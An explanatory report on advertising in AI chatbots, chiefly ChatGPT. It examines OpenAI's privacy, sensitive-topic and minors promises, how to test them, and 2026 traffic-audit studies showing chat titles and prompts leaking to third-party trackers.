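# Verifying that AI chatbots keep conversations from advertisers, and keep ads from sensitive topics and minors

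## How ads in chatbots work and what the companies promise

Several companies that run AI chatbots now cover part of the cost by showing ads beside the answers. The most prominent case is OpenAI's ChatGPT, where ads were first tested on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States. In its announcement of the test, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisers would have no access to anyone's chats, that ads would stay away from topics such as health and politics, and that accounts of people under 18 would carry no ads.

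After the test, OpenAI started pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later it announced ads in 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). According to the Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, OpenAI added 26 countries on 21 October 2026, bringing the latest total to 89. By then, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Only the free plan and a low-cost subscription called Go carry ads. The more expensive plans (Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu) have none, and people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

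### One ad, from submission to report

A shop that sells hiking shoes can buy ChatGPT ads directly through Ads Manager, OpenAI's self-service tool, or through an outside technology firm such as Criteo or Adobe. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, these partners help with budgets, bids and artwork, while OpenAI's own system makes every decision about where an ad appears. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two more intermediaries, Magnite and PubMatic, had joined on the same terms.

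The shop submits its name and logo, a headline, a short text, an image, and the address of its landing page, which opens when somebody clicks the ad. It can also write context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which its shoes would be relevant. A hint might read "people planning a day hike who ask what to wear". OpenAI explains these parts in its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, and warns that hints don't guarantee anything about particular conversations. Finally, the shop sets the most it will pay per thousand views or per click. OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click.

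In an example from an engineering post that OpenAI published in October 2026, a user asks ChatGPT about a two-day trip to Yosemite and, a few messages later, about a shoe brand's new range. One language model writes the answers. A second, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the same conversation for the ad system, condenses it into a text summary, and writes one or more search queries from that summary. Here the query could be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarises the post.

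The ad system searches its stock of ads for matches to the query, filters the results and scores what remains. OpenAI's engineers told the trade publication AdExchanger, in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, that the orchestrator first assesses whether an ad would be useful to the person, and only then its value to the advertiser. For example, a traveller who has mentioned driving their own car to the park should not get an ad for car hire. Often no ad is left to show, which the engineers consider normal.

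If several ads remain, an auction decides among them. OpenAI describes it in its guide as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction but doesn't give a formula. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than a click is worth to them. Relevance weighting multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits. To illustrate the textbook version with invented numbers, suppose shop A bids $5 and has a relevance score of 0.4, while shop B bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. The weighted bids are 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so B wins. B pays the lowest bid that would have matched A's weighted bid, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50.

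The winning ad appears below the answer, labeled as an ad. (OpenAI is also testing a format with several images that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture.) Clicking the ad opens the shop's landing page. Since September 2026, a click can also open a chat with a Sponsored Agent, OpenAI's name for a chatbot that acts on behalf of the business. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced this feature as a test. The advertiser receives the messages a user chooses to send in this chat.

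The shop receives a table of totals showing how often the ad appeared, how many people clicked, what the campaign cost in total, per click and per thousand views, and how many conversions followed. A conversion is a later action that the shop cares about, usually a purchase. View and click counts refresh about every 15 minutes. The shop does not see the conversation or the query that the orchestrator wrote. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, told Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports on prompts or inferred intent, according to Search Engine Journal.

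Every step before that table depends on OpenAI's software reading the conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says the ads system "uses the context of the current conversation", and in some countries and settings it uses a good deal more. OpenAI's promise to keep chats private from advertisers is therefore a promise not to disclose them, and it leaves the company free to use them in its own advertising. A spokesperson told Digiday in December 2026 that OpenAI does not use information from "dots", its always-on assistant, to target ads (Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*). OpenAI has made no such commitment for ordinary ChatGPT conversations on the Free and Go plans, and the ad system as OpenAI has built it could not work under one.

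### Contextual and personalised ads

A setting determines how much of a person's history the system reads. A contextual ad uses only the current conversation and a few basic facts. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists those facts as location, time of day and type of device, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026). A personalised ad can also draw on account data, earlier chats, saved memories (facts about the user that ChatGPT keeps from one chat to the next), and the record of which ads the person clicked or hid.

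With personalisation on, an ad can be based on an earlier conversation rather than the one it appears under. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that someone who once talked about wanting to hike might see an ad for discounted hiking shoes several days later, during a chat about revising a work email. Awan's colleagues say the system takes only "nonsensitive" information from past chats.

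Users can turn off personalisation in the settings, but they still see ads based on the current chat. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI launched with only these contextual ads, and its policy there requires the user's consent for personalised ads. Contextual ads are more private than personalised ones, but in a chatbot they are based on the full text of a conversation, which may contain far more than the few words someone types into a search engine.

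### The tools of online tracking

The process that links a conversation to an ad happens inside OpenAI. Data can also travel through the web browser, using methods that are much older than chatbots and common on websites of all kinds. Most tests of the first promise involve these browser methods.

The oldest is the cookie, a short piece of text that a website asks the browser to store. The browser sends it back with later requests to the same site. A cookie usually holds a long code rather than a name, but the code is enough for the site to recognise a returning visitor.

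A tracking pixel extends this across websites. Suppose the shoe shop wants to know whether its Facebook ads lead to sales. It adds a piece of code from Meta, Facebook's owner, to its own pages. (The code is called a pixel because an invisible image, one pixel wide, used to do the same job.) When a visitor opens a page, the code makes the browser send Meta's servers a report of what happened, for instance that the visitor looked at a certain pair of shoes. The report commonly includes the page's address and may include a cookie that Meta recognises. Meta is a third party here, meaning a company that receives data from a page but is separate from the page's owner.

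A chatbot company can also place such code on the chatbot's own web pages for its own marketing. The code then sends data to an advertising company such as Meta or Google, whether or not that company has ever bought an ad in the chatbot. "Advertiser" and "advertising company" are separate terms here because a chatbot could keep every conversation from the shoe shop, an advertiser, and still send some data about those conversations to Meta, an advertising company.

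OpenAI also collects data as a third party on its advertisers' sites. ai-beat's *ChatGPT ad attribution loop* (2026), which is limited evidence because it summarizes a single technical write-up, describes how this works. When a user clicks an ad in ChatGPT, the link carries a click identifier, an encrypted code that only OpenAI can decrypt. A script from OpenAI on the shop's site copies the code into a cookie. If the visitor later puts something in the basket or buys it, the script sends that event and the code to OpenAI, which matches the purchase to the click. The conversions in the shop's report can come from this matching. The shop can tell that a visitor came from a ChatGPT ad by adding its own labels to the link. Its server also receives the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), as any website's server does.

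Companies can use hashed emails to match people without a cookie. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover an address from its code, but the same address gives the same code no matter who hashes it. If a shop hashes its customer list and OpenAI hashes its users' addresses, the two can compare codes and find the people they have in common. Hashing therefore does very little to hide an address from a company that already has it on file.

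Advertisers can target ChatGPT ads at people on their own contact lists. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload email addresses and phone numbers, raw or hashed, as well as Android advertising IDs (codes that identify a phone to advertisers). OpenAI then checks which entries belong to its users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports these findings and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said that it deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. It also said that targeting the people on a list requires at least 25,000 matched users. (404 Media put the threshold at 25,000 entries in the list, which is a weaker condition because many entries may match nobody.) The personal data goes from the advertiser to OpenAI, so the practice is compatible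 with the promise to keep conversations from advertisers, but it may surprise users who have read that advertisers never receive their email address.

### OpenAI's three promises in their current wording

The fullest statement is in the help page for users, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI last revised in October 2026.

OpenAI says, "We do not share your conversations with ChatGPT with advertisers". It also says that it never sells user data to advertisers and that they never receive users' chats, chat history, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations, IP addresses, or sensitive information such as health details or political views. Advertisers get aggregated figures on how their ads perform. OpenAI describes this as the arrangement for an early test and says it may explore additional kinds of measurement while protecting privacy.

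OpenAI states that ads are "not eligible to appear near" sensitive topics, and gives personal health, mental health and politics as examples. The word "personal", which was not in the launch announcement, could allow ads beside general discussions of health. Ritendra Datta, one of the engineers behind the system, told AdExchanger that OpenAI turns its written policies into machine-learning models because nobody could check millions of requests a minute by hand. These models learn to distinguish conversations about a user's own mental illness, where OpenAI allows no ads, from those about mental illness in general, where an ad may be acceptable. Because the promise restricts where ads appear rather than which products they promote, health and financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, but not beside a conversation about somebody's own health. OpenAI bans all political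 advertising for now.

The third promise is that OpenAI does "not show ads to accounts identified as belonging to users under 18". OpenAI identifies these accounts through age information in the account, such as the age the user gave, and through age prediction, a model's estimate from signals that include how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner uses it and the subjects they discuss. OpenAI says it uses age prediction "where available". The promise therefore covers only the minors whom OpenAI has recognised. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be thirty, and whom the model classifies as an adult, could see ads without OpenAI breaking the promise as worded. OpenAI also now shows ads to some people who have not logged in, and for them it promises only that the ads are suitable for all audiences.

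### What other companies say

Other companies put ads in chatbots before OpenAI did. Microsoft has run contextual ads in its assistant Copilot since 2023, and the AI search engine Perplexity began testing ads in 2024, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. In 2024, Microsoft was also preparing a Copilot feature that would base ads on the entire session instead of the latest prompt, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*.

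Google puts ads in the AI summaries of its search engine, but as of February 2026 it had repeatedly denied wanting to run them in its chatbot, Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal, when people search in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, Google's reports show advertisers a search term that is its "best approximation of the user’s intent". The term describes what one or more users wanted, without giving their own text. OpenAI says it will not provide even that description.

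Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see in its apps, but would exclude topics such as health, religion and political views. This exclusion is closest to OpenAI's second promise, but it only covers using sensitive topics for targeting, whereas OpenAI promises not to place ads next to them. The two promises therefore have to be tested differently. An ad for running shoes beside a chat about depression would break OpenAI's rule but could be consistent with Meta's.

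Anthropic, by contrast, has said that its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads. It promoted this during the Super Bowl in February 2026 with commercials in which a therapist and a fitness trainer interrupt their advice to sell something. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the campaign "clearly dishonest" because ads in ChatGPT are separate from the answers. An ad-free chatbot doesn't need promises to keep ads away from sensitive topics and minors. The promise to keep conversations from advertisers still matters, because tracking code on a chatbot's web page works just as well when the page shows no ads.

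## Turning each promise into a claim that can be tested

OpenAI wrote its promises for users, in everyday words that can be read in several ways. An investigator has to choose a reading before running a test, because the same recording can show a broken promise under one reading but not another. OpenAI also changed both the wording and the product several times in 2026, so a recording from March has to be compared with what OpenAI promised in March.

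### Who counts as an advertiser

OpenAI says that it does not share conversations with advertisers. "Advertisers" most naturally means businesses that buy ads in ChatGPT, such as the shoe shop. But OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites and apps, and to do this it sends some data about its users to the companies that sell the ad space, which it calls marketing partners. In a help article about this, OpenAI gives social networks and large advertising platforms as examples but names no company.

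According to the article, the partners receive cookie IDs, IP addresses, and hashed email addresses or phone numbers, which they can match to accounts on their own services. They also learn a little about what a person did, such as whether they signed up for the free plan or visited a page about an OpenAI product. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with these partners, and that it does not share uploaded files to show people ads elsewhere.

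OpenAI has therefore made two denials, one about advertisers and one about marketing partners. Suppose a tracking pixel on ChatGPT's pages sent the text of a chat to Meta. If Meta only sold ad space to OpenAI, the denial about marketing partners would be false, but the denial about advertisers could still be true on a narrow reading. If Meta also bought ads in ChatGPT, both would be false. A tester who finds a leak should say which denial it contradicts.

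Neither denial covers service providers, the companies that handle data on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 10 September) lists hosting, customer-service and web-analytics firms among them. A hosting firm may have to store conversations for ChatGPT to work, so finding a chat on an outside company's server does not refute either denial. The tester also has to establish the role in which the company received it. Search and shopping partners, which handle what they receive under their own privacy policies, are a harder case. If a shopping company received a query drawn from a chat and also bought ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's wording would leave unclear whether OpenAI had shared a conversation with an advertiser.

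### What counts as a conversation

The clearest breach of the first promise would be an advertiser receiving a user's own words. A tester can type a seeded prompt, a sentence so unusual that nobody else would write it, and look for it in an advertiser's reports or in the requests that the browser sends to a marketing partner. Finding it there would show that the promise was broken, however it is interpreted, unless the tester had sent the sentence to the advertiser directly, such as through a Sponsored Agent.

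It is less clear whether parts or summaries of a conversation count as conversation content. ChatGPT gives each chat a title based on the user's prompt, and someone who types a paragraph about a new diagnosis may get a chat called "Living with epilepsy". The title repeats none of the person's sentences but reveals most of what they would want to keep private. OpenAI lists "chat history" among the things advertisers never receive, and users see that history as a list of titles, so it is reasonable to count a title as conversation content.

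A link to a chat may contain only a code, but if it opens the chat for anyone who has it, as with conversations that users choose to share, sending the link amounts to sending the text. If only the account's owner can open it, the recipient can at most recognise the same chat when the link is sent again.

In an illustration in its February launch announcement, OpenAI says it matches topics to ads without sharing the topics with advertisers. Giving advertisers a report with a column for each user's topic would break that promise. However, an advertiser can often infer the topic without such a report. If the shoe shop writes a context hint about day hikes and somebody clicks the resulting ad, the shop can guess what that person was discussing. No test could show that advertisers learn nothing about topics, because the placement of an ad already reveals something. A test can measure how much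 a click reveals, and whether OpenAI's promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" limit it.

Some of OpenAI's statements are false if read literally. It says advertisers never receive IP addresses and get only aggregated information, yet each ad click gives the advertiser the user's IP address and, if ai-beat's account is correct, a click identifier. The sensible reading is that OpenAI itself does not give advertisers this information in readable form. The first promise then becomes the testable claim that, apart from messages users choose to send to a business, neither OpenAI nor the code on its pages gives an ad buyer or marketing partner any text, title, working link or stated topic from a user's conversation.

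### How the privacy policy changed

In its privacy policy of 27 June 2025, before it had ads, OpenAI denied that it "shared" personal data for advertising across different contexts or processed it for "targeted advertising", as US state privacy laws define those terms. Hindustan Times quoted this denial in *Last resort to reality* (January 2026) and argued that a company that fully kept to it could hardly run an ad business.

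OpenAI nevertheless kept the denial in the new US policy it published when it launched ads on 9 February. The denial could be true even though OpenAI was choosing ads based on people's chats, as security consultant Larry Wigington explains in Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. The state laws use these terms for advertising that follows a person from one company's service to another, whereas ChatGPT's ads use conversations from ChatGPT itself.

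On 30 April OpenAI withdrew it. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* prints the old and new clauses side by side. The old policy let vendors and service providers use the data they received only on OpenAI's instructions. In the new one, OpenAI added "select marketing partners who are not service providers", acknowledged that some state laws call this sharing targeted advertising, and told users how to opt out. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for 1 May, a software-written summary based on dated copies of the policy, matches WIRED's account on these points. WIRED also found that the sharing setting was on by default in two free accounts but not in the Plus and Enterprise accounts it checked.

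OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told WIRED that the company's policy of not sharing conversations with advertisers had not changed, and that it did not share them with marketing partners either. She gave cookie IDs and device IDs as examples of what the partners receive, a shorter list than the one in OpenAI's help article. The new clauses are consistent with her reply but do not guarantee it, because in them OpenAI promises only that the information is "limited". OpenAI explicitly excludes conversations in the help article, an email to users and Christianson's reply, but not in the clauses.

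OpenAI had already disclosed in its February policy that it could receive information about users' purchases from advertisers. Wigington quotes the sentence from that policy, and his copy must be the older text because it still contains the denial of targeted advertising that OpenAI deleted on 30 April. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, was therefore wrong to report that the 30 April policy was the first to include the disclosure. The substantive change came after the policy of 18 May, in which OpenAI still wrote that it "may receive" information from advertisers and data partners, to help measure and improve ads among other purposes. By 10 September it wrote "receive" and had extended the stated purpose to its services in general. It also added that it collects the "ads history and interests" of people on the Free and Go plans. Like uploaded contact lists, this data goes to OpenAI, so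 collecting it does not break the promise about conversations.

PPC Land's mistake may come from comparing OpenAI's US edition of the policy with the edition for most other countries. On 11 May, ConductAtlas recorded the purchase-data sentence as new, but its "before" text was the international edition of 28 April and its "after" text was the US edition of 30 April. In ConductAtlas' list of captures, similar numbers of sentences disappear and return several times in May and June, which suggests that its software kept switching between the two editions. ConductAtlas' record for 22 April wrongly reports that OpenAI removed the passage on marketing partners. The supposedly earlier copy dates from 2 May, so the software had compared the versions in reverse order.

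OpenAI did briefly remove its statement that it does not use sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. WIRED noticed the change on 1 May. OpenAI called the removal an error and restored a similar sentence, which appears in ConductAtlas' copy from the next day.

### How near is "near" a sensitive topic

OpenAI's help page answers the question "Will ads appear in sensitive chats?" with "No," then explains that ads are "not eligible to appear near" sensitive topics. The "No" is a claim about the outcome, so a single ad in a chat about the user's own depression would refute it. The explanation describes a rule inside the ad system. If the system misread the chat and showed an ad, OpenAI could say that the rule existed and the software had made a mistake. Outsiders can observe only whether ads appear, so they should test the "No."

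Testers also have to decide how far "near" extends. For example, a user might describe panic attacks and, ten messages later in the same chat, ask for a lunch recipe and see a meal-kit ad below it. That ad breaks the promise if "near" means anywhere in the same chat, but not if it means directly below a sensitive answer. OpenAI's references to "sensitive chats" and "personal health conversations" suggest the wider reading. Testers can avoid relying on that reading by recording how many messages separate the sensitive passage from the ad.

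With personalisation on, an ad can appear even further from the sensitive chat that prompted it. A user who discussed insomnia one week might see an ad for a sleep aid the next, under a chat about a work email. That ad would not break the placement promise, because nothing sensitive is near it, but it would contradict what OpenAI's engineers told AdExchanger, that the system takes only nonsensitive information from past chats. Testing that statement requires comparing accounts with and without the earlier conversation.

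OpenAI has changed the list of topics since the launch. It narrowed "health" to "personal health" and dropped the word "regulated" from its February phrase "sensitive or regulated topics". If "regulated topics" included finance, a question about mortgages was covered in February and may not be now. Both lists give only examples, so OpenAI and a tester could disagree about whether a subject such as religion or debt is covered. The strongest tests use conversations that every version covers, such as a first-person account of depression or a request for help deciding how to vote.

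### Which minors the third promise covers

The third promise applies to "accounts identified as belonging to users under 18". A tester can check part of it by opening an account with a birth date that makes the user 16. If the account shows an ad, OpenAI has broken the promise, because it had the user's age on file.

Age prediction is harder to check, because an outsider may not know how the model classified a user. If an ad appears in an account that is registered to an adult but used the way a teenager would use it, the model may have classified the user as an adult, which the promise's wording allows. Or it may have classified the user as a minor and the ad system didn't apply the result, which would be a breach. Only OpenAI's records can show which happened. The promise also doesn't protect a child who uses a parent's account.

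The largest gap opened when OpenAI extended ads to people who had not logged in, which PPC Land dates to about 23 April. These people have no account that OpenAI could identify as a minor's, so a logged-out fourteen-year-old can see an ad without OpenAI breaking its promise. For these visitors, a tester can check only whether the ads suit all audiences.

OpenAI words its promise about marketing partners differently. It says it does not share data about "users we know to be under 18" with them for targeted advertising, but it doesn't explain whether this includes users its model only predicts are under 18. If it doesn't, OpenAI could withhold ads in ChatGPT from a teenager the model has identified as a minor and still send identifiers from that teenager's browser to an advertising company.

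### One breach against many clean tests

A promise that something never happens is much easier to refute than to confirm, because one well-documented breach shows that it is false. The tester must rule out other explanations, such as a browser extension sending the data, and must identify who received it. Even then, one case does not show how common the problem is.

Tests that find no breaches can only put an upper limit on how common breaches are. Suppose an ad appears in a share *p* of sensitive conversations, and a tester checks *n* of them, chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no ad in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees no ads in 300 conversations can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number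 of clean tests, so 3,000 clean conversations would lower it to 0.1 percent. Even that limit would allow many breaches at ChatGPT's scale. If people held ten million sensitive conversations a day (an invented figure), 0.1 percent would be 10,000 conversations with ads each day.

The limit means little unless ads could have appeared in the tested conversations. ChatGPT shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which aren't saved to the user's history, so finding none there isn't evidence that OpenAI's filter works. Ordinary conversations often have no ads either. If ads appear in only 10 percent of comparable neutral chats, a limit of 1 percent in sensitive chats means that the filter could still be missing up to a tenth of the ads it should block. Testers therefore need to run neutral conversations from the same accounts for comparison.

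Investigators can learn more about tracking code by varying the test conditions than by repeating the same test. Code on a web page tends to do the same thing each time under the same conditions, so a hundred recordings from one account may show little more than the first. A different plan, country, app or cookie setting may change the result. Given the default settings WIRED found, an investigator who recorded only a Plus account might find that no marketing data leaves the browser and miss what happens to people on the free plan. Browser recordings cannot rule out server-side sharing, in which OpenAI's servers send data directly to another company.

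### What each source of evidence can see

Four sources of evidence can help test the promises. The first is recorded traffic, a copy of what a browser or app sends and receives, including the ads that reach a test account. Second, an investigator can buy ads to see what OpenAI gives an advertiser. Third, an inspector inside the company can examine its code, logs and contracts if OpenAI allows it. Fourth, a regulator or court can order OpenAI to hand over records and answer questions.

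| Promise | Recorded traffic | Buying ads | Inspection inside the company | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers receive no conversations | Data that the browser or app sends to outside companies, but not server-side sharing | The reports, click data and messages that one buyer receives, but not what other buyers or marketing partners receive | Server-side sharing and the contents of each transfer, within the agreed scope | Contracts, internal messages and surviving logs, from OpenAI and from the companies that received data |
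| Ads stay away from sensitive topics | Ads beside the tester's own conversations, but not how OpenAI classified them | Whether OpenAI accepts context hints about sensitive topics, but not the conversations beside the ads | The system's classifications and its error rate across real conversations | Internal rules, error measurements, complaints and decisions about known failures |
| Accounts of minors carry no ads | Ads in accounts with a stated age under 18, but not OpenAI's age prediction for other accounts | Very little, because totals of views and clicks do not reveal who saw an ad | The age label on each account and the ads it received; true ages require separate proof | Records of ads shown to known minors, and internal studies of those whom the system missed |

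An inspector can combine these sources. For example, OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, which sets the data-processing terms for its advertising tools, refers to a public list of the outside firms (sub-processors) that handle data for those tools. An inspector could compare that list with the destinations in OpenAI's logs and ask about any company that appears only in the logs.

Inspectors and regulators can lose evidence if they act too late. OpenAI keeps ads data on its servers for up to 30 days after a user clears it, and generally removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal reasons. A regulator who wants to reconstruct which ad appeared beside which conversation may therefore need a preservation order before OpenAI removes the records.

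## Recording what a chatbot sends to outside companies

A browser has to assemble every request before encrypting it, so anyone who uses a chatbot in their own browser can record what the browser sends and where. Chrome's built-in developer tools are enough for this. In 2026, three research groups used such recordings to find out whether chatbots pass conversations to other companies. The groups were at the University of California, Davis; Stony Brook University in New York; and IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid.

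### The steps of a traffic audit

The tester starts with a browser that holds no cookies, history or extensions, and opens a new account with a name and email address created for the test. Anything personal in the recording then comes from this session and not from earlier browsing. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, the Davis study, used Chrome because it lacks the tracking protection of Safari and Firefox, which could hide some of the traffic. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, the Stony Brook study, opened two accounts on general-purpose chatbots that allowed registration by email, one with a Gmail address and one with an address on their own mail server. On specialised chatbots they used only a Gmail address. (The study's date is that of the conference where it will appear. The team made its recordings in May 2026.)

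A clean browser isn't logged in to Facebook, so the recording lacks the account cookies that many users' browsers would send to Meta. To learn whether Meta could identify a user, a tester has to repeat the session while logged in to a Facebook account.

Next, the tester types a seeded prompt. The Davis team used "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health matter with a request that depends on location. The Stony Brook team asked about the weather in a city and then, in a new chat, for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. For health chatbots, they also wrote a prompt describing anxiety symptoms and an interest in medication. Ordinary phrases like these work because the recording contains only the tester's own traffic. After the chatbot replies, the tester notes the chat's web address and the title the chatbot gave it, and searches the recording for those too.

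The recording should start as soon as the page opens and include the address, headers (technical information about the request), cookies and body of every request. The tester also has to decide when to stop recording. Jazlan and colleagues stopped when the chatbot had finished its reply. Bekos and colleagues continued with a second chat and then switched back and forth between the two chats.

The recorded data is often compressed or encoded, so a search for the plain prompt would miss some copies. In a web address, the Davis prompt becomes "pregnancy+test+near+me". In base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, the word "pregnancy" becomes "cHJlZ25hbmN5". The Davis team therefore decompressed and decoded everything before searching for the prompt, words from it, the reply, the title, the chat's address and identifier, and the test user's name, email and cookies.

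To find a hashed email, the tester computes the hash of the known address and searches for the result. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "test@example.com" into a 64-character code that begins "973dfe46". Jazlan and colleagues computed hashes of the original text and its uppercase and lowercase versions, using up to eleven functions.

This kind of search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a request that contained a paraphrase of the prompt or a copy encrypted with an unknown key. The studies' leak counts are therefore minimums for the sessions they recorded.

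Finally, the tester works out who received each match, starting with the registered part of the address, such as facebook.com in www.facebook.com. Different names can belong to the same owner. ChatGPT's page at chatgpt.com also contacts openai.com, which is not a third party because OpenAI owns both, and Google receives tracking data at google.com, doubleclick.net and googleadservices.com, among others. Bekos and colleagues checked their list of owners against two public databases of trackers and confirmed 97 percent of the entries in at least one of them. They left out companies that only deliver files, process payments or manage cookie consent.

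Domain names can also mislead in the other direction, because data sent to a chatbot company's own address may still reach an outside company. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send data to an address on chatgpt.com in a format that belongs to Datadog, a company that monitors software for its customers. They counted this as first-party traffic because OpenAI owns the address. A browser recording cannot show whether OpenAI's servers then shared the data.

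### How a conversation gets into tracking data

A traffic recording shows that a title left the browser, but not how the tracking code obtained it. To find out, Bekos and colleagues used VisibleV8, a modified version of the browser underlying Chrome that logs every step a page's scripts take. The log shows which script read a piece of text, which part of the page the text came from, and which request sent it out. Together, the two studies describe several ways tracking code obtains titles.

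These leaks most often come through the page title, the text on a browser tab. Tracking code collects it by default because it is harmless on most websites. In an online shop, it might be "Men's Running Shoes". But chatbots give each chat its own page, and many use the conversation title as the page title, so the same code, with the same settings, collects a summary of what the user asked. Bekos and colleagues traced leaks on nine chatbots in detail, and on eight of them scripts read the title from document.title, a standard page property. Meta's pixel uses a different command to get the same text. The researchers think the leaks are inadvertent.

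A chat's title usually doesn't exist until the chatbot has replied, so code that runs earlier can't collect it. The leak happens later, when the user does something else. In the detailed tests, six of the nine chatbots sent the title or the prompt to an outside company when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier chat. On Writesonic, a writing assistant, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website use.

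A page's address can also contain parts of the conversation. You.com put the user's whole prompt into it, and Google's advertising code copied the address into its own requests. Each prompt that Bekos and colleagues submitted appeared in an average of 92 requests to Google. Most chatbots put only an identifier in the address, a long code that stands for the chat. Fifteen of the 20 chatbots in the Davis study sent such a code or the full address to at least one outside company. SeaArt, an image generator with a chat function, sent its code or address to twelve destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and Yandex.

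A chat's identifier contains none of the conversation, but a company that receives it may be able to use it to open the chat. In May 2026 the Madrid researchers announced that Grok and Perplexity had sent Meta and others links with weak access control, and that in some cases anyone with the link could read the chat (IMDEA Networks press release, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, 2026). A tester can check for this by opening each leaked link in a second browser that isn't logged in.

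Session replay exposes the most text. A session replay service records what a page displays and what the user does there, so the page's owner can play back the visit and see where people got stuck. A chatbot's page displays the conversation, so the recording can include it. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the exact prompt and readable parts of the reply to Clarity, Microsoft's replay service. On ChatOn, Clarity received a sentence about which pharmacies sell pregnancy tests. All three pages displayed the user's name and email address, so Clarity received those too. Bekos and colleagues observed Clarity collecting the prompt from the text box on two other services, Writesonic and ZenoChat, before the chat had a title. A company that uses session replay can mask the conversation, and a tester can confirm the masking by searching for the prompt again.

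Some pages include widgets, small tools that other companies provide and that need data to work. Genspark displayed a Google map for the pregnancy test prompt and put the entire prompt in the map's web address. Jazlan and colleagues point out that Genspark could have searched for the place on its own servers and given Google only the coordinates. Claude and Mistral had a help widget from Intercom, a customer-support company. The widget sent Intercom the user's name, email address and account number as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened it. Support companies commonly act as service providers, so a transfer like this would not by itself contradict a promise about advertisers.

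Other tools record clicks. On Manus, the analytics service Amplitude logged the text of whatever the user clicked, so when the Stony Brook team clicked a chat in the sidebar, Amplitude logged the chat's title.

### What the three groups found

The Madrid researchers followed their announcement about four chatbots with a paper on nine, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Rijo (2026) summarised it for the trade publication PPC Land in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The paper's study design differs from those of the two American studies in several ways.

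| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | IMDEA paper, as Rijo describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 websites | 42 websites, 17 of them for health, law or education | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
| Time and place | By the end of April 2026 | 6–20 May 2026, eastern United States | May 2026, Spain |
| Actions | One prompt | Two prompts and switching between chats, then single actions such as scrolling or deleting | Health prompts, with and without sharing the chat |
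| Cookie choice | Not compared | Accepted | Ignored, rejected and accepted |
| Accounts | New accounts | Free accounts, or none where possible | Guest, free and paid |

In the Davis study, 17 of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, a privacy-focused service from DuckDuckGo. The recordings contained 178 combinations of a chatbot and an outside domain. Advertising was the largest category, with 73. Contact alone is weak evidence that a chatbot shares conversations, since a page may only be fetching a font or a map. It is much more serious that three services sent conversation text to Clarity. Their privacy policies named several recipients of user data but not Clarity.

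Seven of the 20 services, including ChatGPT, offered private or temporary chats. Jazlan and colleagues found no prompt, title, chat identifier, name or email going to any third party in those sessions. There were 13 chatbot-domain combinations, and the only outside companies left were Datadog, Google and the map company Mapbox.

The project page by Jazlan and colleagues shows 178 and 13 side by side, but this comparison overstates the benefit of private chats. The larger number covers all 20 chatbots and the smaller one only seven. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, the services with the worst leaks, had no private mode to test, so they are not among the seven. The team also started recording private sessions only after the private chat had begun, which leaves out anything the page sent while loading in its normal mode. None of the companies advertises private chats as protection from trackers.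 The notices in these chats mainly cover storage, training and personalisation, so a company could add tracking without contradicting its notice.

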